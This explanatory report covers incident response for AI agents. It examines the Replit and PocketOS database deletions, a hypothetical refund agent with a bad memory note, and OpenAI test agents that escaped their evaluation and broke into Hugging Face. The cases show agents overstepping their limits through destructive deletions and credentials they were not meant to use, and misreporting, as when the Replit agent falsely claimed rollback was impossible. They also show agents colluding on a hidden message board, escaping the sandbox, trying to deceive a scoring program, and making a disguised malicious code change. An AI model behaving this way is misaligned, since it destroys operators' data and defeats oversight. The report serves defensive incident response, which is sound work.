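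The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a deception but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so the answer may have been a bad guess. The invented data is harder to explain as a guess. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged what the agent told him.

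Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The company also gave the agent Replit's documentation. The separate databases matter most, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### The PocketOS database

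On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent came from Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with one request, in nine seconds.

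Railway confirms the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which prints the same command and volume identifier and adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know it could do anything else. If PocketOS had filled in a credential inventory from memory, it would have recorded the wrong scope for this token.

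Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the screen for creating them did not make the choice obvious. A project token would still have allowed more than Crane needed, since Abdelwahab mentioned permissions for particular actions only for OAuth.

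On the Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. It recovered the data within days, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, had deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

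When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane treats this as a confession. Part of it is easy to check, since the request log shows the deletion and the conversation shows whether anyone asked for it. The guess about staging is harder to check because the agent may have made up that explanation afterwards, a risk Shavit and colleagues had warned about.

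Such cases have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Investigating without an attacker

No intruder was involved at Replit or PocketOS, so asking who got in, as security teams often do first, would not have explained either incident. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents covered in the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, though those incidents mostly predate today's agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 agent-related events disclosed from 2022 onwards. In 336 of them a generative AI agent took some action, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. Most of the rest are demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported, so the percentage depends on what people choose to publish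 and does not measure how often agents in use cause harm.

Failures are also hard to confirm by rerunning the agent. If an agent makes a particular mistake in 10% of runs, there is about a 35% chance that ten repeats won't show it (0.9¹⁰). An engineer would need 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The repeats also have to match the original circumstances. To reproduce the Replit failure, someone would have to recreate whatever made the database queries return empty results.

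For both reasons, investigators depend heavily on what the operator recorded at the time. They should check the agent's later statements, especially when the next step depends on them. If Lemkin had believed the data was gone, he might have started over.

### Causes and the records that reveal them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts how investigators in aviation and other dangerous industries look for causes. In its account, choices in an agent's design and the circumstances of a run lead to an error in how the agent handles its task, and the error leads to harm. The table applies the paper's categories to the Replit case.

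| Type of cause | What it covers | Most useful records | In the Replit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | Standing instructions, logs from the surrounding software, system documentation, change logs | No software enforced the freeze |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | Users' requests, outside text the agent read, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Testing and live use shared a database; queries came back empty |
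| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Written reasoning, the model's responses and actions | The agent chose destructive commands despite the freeze |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions, along with times and identifiers, can help with all three types. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for what investigators can observe in the agent's behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do. They acknowledge that system and context can be hard to tell apart, and suggest choosing whichever label points to a useful repair. In the Replit case, the company could enforce freezes in software, and until it did, a customer could keep important data elsewhere.

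EchoLeak, a well-known flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public reports do not show whether the agent mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would need the email, the prompts inside the system, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

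They therefore want operators and developers to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the surrounding software. Reports shared outside the company could contain a redacted version. They suggest a limited storage period that the company extends when it opens an investigation, and a longer one for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the exact model version and its settings. Companies whose vendors have agreed to store nothing may have no such records.

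The framework gives investigators a checklist of possible causes, but Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way. Nearly a year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

### The first response procedures

In October 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open industry project, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, which builds on the NIST SP 800-61 cycle and adds advice for AI systems at each stage. The framework lists the fields that logs should contain, including the identity behind each action, the full prompt and response, the model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and a trace identifier. An operator who logs these fields would record the message text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

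CoSAI recommends containment steps that depend on the system's design. Teams quarantine the suspect source if the system retrieves documents, reset the memory and separate the sessions if it has a memory, and disable tools and tighten permissions if it is an agent. CoSAI also tells teams to make forensic copies first. This is essential because resetting a memory or purging a conversation destroys the best evidence of what went wrong. Raw outputs also need saving because the model may not produce them again.

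CoSAI's framework includes six sample playbooks that software can partly carry out. The playbook for prompt injection calls for suspending the session if the planted text came from a user, and for taking the agent offline if the text was in its configuration. All six playbooks deal with attacks. "Rogue Agentic AI" has one line in a table of incident types, with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when someone thanks it. A team facing the PocketOS deletion could use the framework's advice on logs, roles and containment but would have to write its own playbook.

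NIST's workshop of May 2026 took up the same problem. Judging by the abstracts that NIST published, several speakers wanted to adapt the existing cycle. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services described AI response as the same planning applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies but named four places where agents strain it:

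- Signs of trouble may appear first in the model's reasoning.
- Containment has to limit what an agent may do, where older plans cut off part of a network.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system, as well as a repaired system.
- Investigators need the conditions for rerunning a failure, and someone has to have saved them before it happened.

The second point fits both database cases. Each agent did its damage through a connection it was allowed to use, so a firewall would have treated the traffic as ordinary. Because finding the cause of an incident can take weeks, Brennen, who also spoke, recommended that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before launch that sets out what happens to the system in the meantime.

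### Ninety wrong refunds

To see how these pieces fit together, suppose the refund agent can save notes for its later runs. On Friday at 9:00, a customer reports a broken lamp from a delivery that fell off a van. The head of support tells the agent to refund every lamp in that delivery without asking for photos. The agent saves the note "Refund lamps without checking for damage."

Over the next three days, the agent completes 600 runs and issues 400 refunds averaging $40. Ninety of them, worth $3,600, go to customers who merely disliked their lamps. Most runs include only one refund, so the rule for multiple refunds is not triggered. On Monday at 9:00, the finance manager notices that lamp refunds have tripled. Nobody yet knows about the note or how many refunds are wrong.

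The shop will need these records, some of which the usual trace and the basic inventory lack:

| Step | From the traces | From the credential inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Trace identifier, refund number, credential used | Every program that uses the payments key |
| Contain | Runs in progress and their latest step | Owner, how to revoke, what else stops, how long revocation takes |
| Preserve evidence | Full text, memory reads and writes, versions of the model, instructions and tools | A copy of the entries as they stood that morning |
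| Establish scope | Memory entries read, order number, amount, time | Everything the agent's credentials could read or change |
| Undo | Refund number, customer, what the agent told the customer | The person who can approve corrections |
| Find the cause | Inputs, results, reasoning, the run that wrote each memory entry | The scope that allowed the action |
| Restart | Versions after the repair, results of test runs | The new key, its limits and its expiry |

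To classify the incident, the shop first has to determine whether someone used a stolen key or the agent malfunctioned. Staff match the weekend's lamp refunds in the payment log to the traces and find that the agent issued all of them. If any refunds had not matched, staff would have used the inventory to decide which other programs to check first. The shop can provisionally treat the case as a malfunction, though a customer could still have planted something that the agent read.

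### Choosing a way to contain it

The shop has five options. The table assumes that the refund agent still shares its payments key with the returns software, and that a person needs five minutes to check a refund.

| Option | Speed | Evidence lost | Harm to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the refund tool | Seconds, if the agent's software has a switch for it | None | Refunds wait; the agent still answers questions |
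| Require approval for each refund | Minutes, if the approval step already exists | None | Refunds slow down and take about 11 hours of staff time a day |
| End one session | Seconds | Anything the software has not yet saved | One customer waits |
| Revoke the payments key | About a minute, plus any delay before the payment company refuses it | Little, if staff first copy the key's details | Returns stop too |
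| Stop the whole system | Seconds to minutes | Whatever exists only in the running programs | Every ticket waits, and some runs stop halfway |

Pausing the refund tool is the best first step here, because it stops the losses without destroying anything. Once staff are available, the shop can turn the tool back on and require their approval for refunds, so that customers with broken goods get their money. Ending a session would achieve almost nothing, because the next run would read the same note.

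The choice would be different for an agent that can run commands. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and sent its own request to Railway, so if an operator had switched off one of its tools, it might simply have looked for another route. An operator should stop such an agent and revoke the credentials it could reach. If a thief has the key, only revoking it will help, because the thief does not go through the agent.

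Stopping everything can create new errors. If someone shuts the agent down after it has refunded a lamp but before it has marked the order as refunded, it may refund the lamp again on restart. Saul cited killing an agent in the middle of a workflow as an example of a difficult containment decision. Staff can limit the damage by using the traces to list unfinished runs and checking each against the payment log.

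The faster the harm is growing, the less time the team can spend copying evidence before it contains the incident. The agent has been issuing 1.25 wrong refunds an hour, so a ten-minute delay would cost about $8 on average. In the earlier lamp run, it issued a refund every second, so the same delay could have allowed 600 refunds. PocketOS had nine seconds to respond. CoSAI's advice to copy first is therefore sound for slow incidents, but in fast ones the team should start with a measure that leaves the evidence intact, such as pausing a tool.

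Brennen's list of topics for a response policy includes when to watch an incident and when to intervene. Watching an attacker for an hour might reveal a second stolen key. Watching a malfunction is usually less useful, because the shop can rerun the agent in a copy of its systems without losing money. The policy should also name who decides. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline and an engineer carries it out. The shop needs someone available in each role outside working hours too, such as on a Sunday night.

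### Saving evidence and finding the wrong refunds

With refunds paused, the shop suspends automatic deletion of traces. It copies the agent's memory, instructions and settings, and saves the relevant orders as they stand, since a later change to an order would make the agent's decision look different. If a vendor hosts the model, the shop cannot copy it, but it can record the exact version and ask how long that version will remain available. Someone notes who made each copy and when, in case a customer or an insurer disputes the findings.

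Recovery tools can destroy evidence. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a Replit rollback also discards any conversation with the agent that took place after the chosen restore point. A user in Lemkin's position should therefore export the conversation before restoring the database.

Next, the shop has to find every wrong refund. A reviewer reads a few of the suspicious traces and sees that the agent retrieved the lamp note in each. The shop then searches all 600 runs for that note or any text derived from it, and finds 96 runs, which issued 118 refunds. Staff compare each refund with its ticket and order and decide that 28 were right and 90 wrong. At five minutes per refund, this takes about ten hours. If the traces did not record memory reads, staff could not narrow the search and would have to check all 400 refunds, which would take 33 hours.

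The count of wrong refunds may not cover all the harm. The agent may also have told customers that they could keep the lamps, or marked good stock as damaged. The inventory lists what else the agent could have changed. The agent's other business credentials only let it read tickets and orders, so the shop can rule out altered orders unless one of those entries is wrong, as PocketOS's entry would have been.

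### Undoing the damage and restarting

The shop can ask the 90 customers to return the lamps or the refunds, or accept the $3,600 loss, which may be less than the correspondence would cost. A person should approve the plan, which leaves the 28 correct refunds unchanged, and staff should record each correction against the refund number so that nobody charges a customer twice.

Restoring an old copy of all the data can cause further trouble. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, although the payment company, Stripe, was still billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. Before restoring, an operator should ask whoever hosts the data what other copies exist, and try the restoration on a separate system. At PocketOS, the agent was unreliable about what copies existed, and Railway's own screens also made the backups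 look unavailable.

To find the cause, the shop replays the 96 tickets with and without the note. If the wrong refunds mostly disappear without it, the shop still has to explain how the note came about. The trace of Friday's run shows the head of support's message, and then the agent saving its own version. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the agent made an error of understanding when it turned an exception for one delivery into a rule for all lamps. There was also a system factor, because the software let a note from one run govern every later run without anyone's approval. If the note had come from a customer's ticket, the shop would now reclassify the case as a possible attack.

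Before restarting the agent, the shop repairs its memory, sets a rule for who may approve new notes, and reruns the saved tickets. It should also give the agent its own payments key. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases with extra monitoring. The shop might keep requiring approval for lamp refunds for a week, then drop the requirement for a small share of tickets. If refunds have waited for two days, releasing them all at once would pay out about $10,600 and hit the daily limit of $8,000. Someone signs off the restart and files the test results with the decision, which gives the agent's overseers the kind of evidence that Lambros wants from a recovery.

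### Repairing the agent's memory

Pausing the refund tool stopped the payments but did not remove the note. If the shop had switched the tool back on that afternoon, the agent would have read the note and resumed the payments. Similarly, when a monitor blocks a payment or an approver refuses it, the stored text that led the agent to attempt it remains and can lead to another attempt with the next customer.

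Deleting the note may not be enough either. Suppose the agent's software summarizes the agent's notes each week, and early on Monday it wrote a summary containing the line "Lamp refunds need no evidence." The agent would follow the summary even after the note was deleted. The rule could also be in a stored procedure for handling lamps, another agent's memory, or a search index that still holds the old text. The agent might also reread Friday's ticket and write the note again.

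Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed research on agents that change their own memories, skills or procedures as they work. They point out that harmless stored information can become unsafe when an agent uses it more widely than its source justified, as happened with the head of support's instruction. They also explain that a repair is harder to prove than an attack, because a single success shows that an attack works, while a repair has to hold everywhere the stored information could be used again.

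A thorough repair of the shop's agent would go as follows:

1. Stop the agent from writing to its memory, and copy the memory as it stands.
2. Find the run that created the bad note, then every summary, procedure or other entry derived from it.
3. Replace the note with one that names the damaged delivery and has an end date. Simply deleting it would lose a valid exception.
4. Rebuild the summaries from the corrected notes, and clear old copies from search indexes and other agents.
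5. Test the agent in new sessions, on lamp tickets from the damaged delivery and from others.
6. Let it write to its memory again, and repeat the tests after some days of normal work.

The second step is practical only if each memory entry records which run wrote it and which earlier entries it drew on. Without those records, the shop could search for the word "lamp", but the search would miss a summary that says "lighting products". It could instead restore the whole memory as it was before 9:00 on Friday. That reliably removes the note and everything derived from it, if the shop has a copy and restores the other agents' memories too. But the shop would lose three days of useful notes, and would have to keep the agent from relearning the rule from Friday's ticket.

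CoSAI's playbook for memory attacks covers part of this. The team isolates the session and the suspect memory, analyses the entries, and then deletes or relabels them, resetting the agent if the attack affected its planning. The next step is to log the incident, with no test of whether the behaviour returns. Research has a similar gap. Chen, Feng and colleagues found plenty of work on keeping bad information out of memory and on blocking its immediate effects, but little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from it or on how the agent behaves once it starts learning again. Until there is more evidence, an operator can reduce the need for repair by giving notes an expiry date and requiring a person's approval before a note becomes a rule for other runs.

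## July to November 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and other large investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to investigate an event with far more records than anyone could read. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face responded to the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not know for more than a week that its agents were involved.

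OpenAI was evaluating the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into target programs in a closed environment. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but with fewer safeguards than customers get.

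The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would attack another company. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that attacks on surrounding systems could become more than 100 times rarer when it gave the models the software and standing instructions from its products. The lessons about response carry over much better, because operators of deployed agents also struggle with widely shared secrets, weekend alerts and logs too long to read, as both companies did. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

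### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

By OpenAI's account, its agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11, and ran their own commands on one that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company discovered the intrusion by correlating several signals. Correlation helps because a single signal often has an innocent explanation. For example, a server may read its own settings when it starts, and an engineer may use a token from a hotel. If a server reads its settings at an odd hour and one of the tokens in them is then used from an unfamiliar address, an innocent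 explanation is much less likely.

The disclosure does not directly explain why nobody acted sooner, but the repairs suggest that alerts may have been slow to reach responders at weekends. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about two-thirds of the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed took place on that Saturday and Sunday. The agents averaged 320 actions an hour on Saturday, so each hour of delay in responding to an alert could give them hundreds more attempts.

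### Replacing credentials and rebuilding machines

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used. It also revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It did not list them publicly, but OpenAI's account gives an idea of how many there were. The agents had obtained:

- credentials for production databases
- keys to cloud accounts and to the company's private network
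- the private key for its code repositories
- several kinds of token for its internal messaging system
- dozens of keys for outside services

The agents reached all of this from servers used to process datasets. An inventory that listed only this use would have badly understated what an intruder could do from them.

The precautionary replacements were sensible because logs may not show every secret that an intruder read. But each replacement can break a program that nobody knew was using the old key. The Drift customers faced the same choice in 2025.

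Some of the credentials the agents used were already public. On July 10, one agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Code from the benchmark was spread across its machines, and staff could not tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a machine can be quicker than proving that it is clean. The Cloud Security Alliance says the measures that worked included replacing credentials on a large scale and using infrastructure that staff replace instead of repairing.

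### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

For its first disclosure, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the investigation. But an investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the vendors' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI's offices until OpenAI let them use its model without the restrictions.

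Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which is good advice for a company with the hardware and staff. A small shop could ask its vendor in advance how an investigator gets an exemption from the safeguards, or hire a security firm that already has a suitable model. Incidents without an attacker should be easier to investigate, since a complaint about a lamp contains nothing that a safeguard would block.

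Hugging Face published a fuller account on July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13 and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Much of the evidence came from a third party's code-testing service that the agents had used as their base. While cutting the agents off, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs stored there. It then worked out which commands these logs recorded and matched them with its own server logs.

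Hugging Face had to compare the agents' logs with its own because the agents' logs recorded attempts, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Counting attempts would have greatly overstated the damage. On July 16, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. By July 27, it reported that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. The only customer records they had read were technical data about search queries.

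That finding covers customers' material, not the company's own. OpenAI adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. The total of 17,600 includes only actions that investigators could recover, so the true number is probably higher.

Hugging Face was lucky to obtain the intruder's logs, whereas an operator should already have its own agent's logs. Even with the logs, Hugging Face did not know on July 16 which model was behind the intrusion. It wondered whether someone had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open model. It needed OpenAI to identify the model.

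### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and many used the same credential for it. Starting in May, some agents used the store to leave notes for one another. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the store this way and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

Several more warnings followed before OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face:

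| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | The package store had failed overnight, and staff found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator access | Took the store offline, preserved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed the tests on July 7 |
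| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face, established the link and blocked the benchmark |

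By June 27, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, the responders had identified the evaluation responsible and knew that its agents were exchanging messages, but they saw no need to stop the evaluation. A network scan may seem normal in a test of hacking ability, just as a hundred refunds a day seem normal for a refund agent. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

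The investigation of July 5 had a different weakness. Staff repaired the store and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had found the board eight days earlier. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming, and soon had a new message board. A search for earlier alerts from the same evaluation might have connected the two findings. An operator can make that search part of the procedure for every incident.

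On July 19, the delay between the alert and the response caused measurable harm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59, they gained full control of one of the machines that hosted their environment. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

OpenAI has since said that its monitors, which read the models' reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These limits would have stopped the July 19 runs by about 13:03, well before agents read the secrets. They also mean that staff now need a reason to let an activity continue after such an alert, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

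An operator with customers waiting has to be more selective about what it pauses. Pausing all refunds at every flag from the shop's monitor would halt the service several times a day, mostly for false alarms. The shop could instead pause only the flagged run, and stop the whole workflow only for a short list of serious signs, such as payments that no trace accounts for.

### How the two investigations met

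When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it asked only whether it might be a victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, while OpenAI dates it to July 17. The link emerged on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store in its evidence, along with the outside storage account that OpenAI had just discovered.

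The stolen credentials linked the two companies' records, much as a trace identifier links records from two systems. Comparing the records three days earlier might have revealed the connection at once. When an operator learns that a supplier has had an intrusion, it should also ask whether its own agents could have caused the intrusion. The supplier can check for the operator's network addresses and account names without seeing any of the operator's traces.

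### Getting the agents fully stopped

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders in the package store that the agents had used for messages. Deleting accounts would not have been enough, because the day before, agents from a separate test had come across a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the store, and had used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. These agents had taken no part in the original theft.

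Responders have to search every place where an agent could have saved something that other agents can read, as with the lamp note. If an agent may have copied a signing key, responders have to replace the key itself, because anyone who holds it can issue new credentials as fast as staff revoke the old ones.

OpenAI also needed time to find everything it wanted to stop. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another version still running with little traffic. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work. Stopping deployed agents this way depends on an up-to-date agent registry.

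In an emergency briefing after the intrusion, the Cloud Security Alliance advised security chiefs to list their high-risk agents that week and give the riskiest a shutdown mechanism that works independently of the agent. It also recommended detection that connects activity across agents, identities and systems, whereas many teams handle alerts one by one. The June 27 alert only partly supports the recommendation on detection, because OpenAI's staff did connect the alert to the agents' message board and then let the evaluation run.

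### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They relied mainly on about 1,300 unredacted transcripts (traces that include the model's written reasoning) and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

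Reviewers could not simply read all the transcripts, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person who reads 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, for all of them.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading and classify what they found, and checked selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to the model, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to raise their per-minute text processing limit tenfold. An operator that plans to review traces this way after an incident should find out beforehand whether its vendor can do the same.

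The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out, and some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model as the analysis agents.

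Random checks gave them some protection. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had a record of only a little over 90% of what the agents did there. The shop could do a similar check with little effort by picking 100 random refunds from the payment log and looking for each in its traces.

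OpenAI's selection of transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not use this set to work out what share of the agents that saw the message board went on to attack, because it left out most of those that did not. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they attacked anyone. From this larger set, the investigators also learned that they had misread a word that kept appearing in the messages. They had thought it referred to a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work.

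### What the transcripts revealed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the activity was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful to the group and tended to help other agents.

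Wijk and colleagues worked out how the agents organised themselves by following assignments from the board into the transcripts of the agents that carried them out. Reading the transcripts one at a time would not have revealed this. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and many recipients passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine contained work that traced back to that agent. No person had authorised any of this delegation.

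The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of their motive. Hugging Face, which had only records of actions, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack similarly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them so that they could deceive the scoring program. Many were already convinced that their task had no solution. This explanation has better support because the agents wrote it down repeatedly and in detail, at a time when they showed little concern that anyone would read their reasoning. The difference matters for repairs because agents looking for the scoring method would still have had a reason to break in if Hugging Face had removed every solution from its servers.

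Many of the tasks may indeed have been impossible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to end up on the board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around a missing or broken tool. In Ezell and colleagues' classification of causes, the training was a system factor and the impossible tasks were a contextual factor.

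This applies to deployed agents too. If a customer asks the refund agent to correct an order that the shop has already archived, the agent may have no permitted way to do it. The shop should give the agent an easy way to report that a task is impossible, and count those reports. A reviewer could start with the runs where a tool kept failing, since an agent is most likely to try a workaround in those runs.

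### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. They agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and how OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent a repeat. The investigators could publish the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not yet public. For example, it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

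The most serious objection to these terms is that they left out OpenAI's own response. Other operators could probably learn most from why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, and OpenAI's report is the main source on that question. The agreed period also began on June 26, a month after an internal team had seen the message board. OpenAI discusses both candidly, but nobody outside the company was assigned to check its account.

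Independence is another concern. METR took no payment apart from free use of the model, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot see those judgment calls and have to take the conclusions partly on trust. The investigators also could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and relied on the company to extract the data they asked for.

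On the other hand, OpenAI had agreed to only two days of access but twice invited the investigators back after they raised problems with the data. Their findings are unflattering to the company and far more detailed than anything outsiders could have learned from Hugging Face's records. The redactions therefore seem less of a problem than the investigation's limited scope. An operator that wants outsiders to investigate an incident should arrange in advance for them to examine its alerts and decisions as well as its agents.

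### What a replay can show

OpenAI reviewed the incident and concluded that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

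Running a monitor over old traces is a fair test of whether it recognises what happened. The test cannot show how people would have responded to an alert, and on June 27 they received one and let the evaluation continue. It also cannot show what the agents would have done after a block. The agents were unusually persistent and might have tried another route that appears in no trace. As with the monitor for its long-running agent, OpenAI tested against misbehaviour it already knew about and did not publish a false alarm rate.

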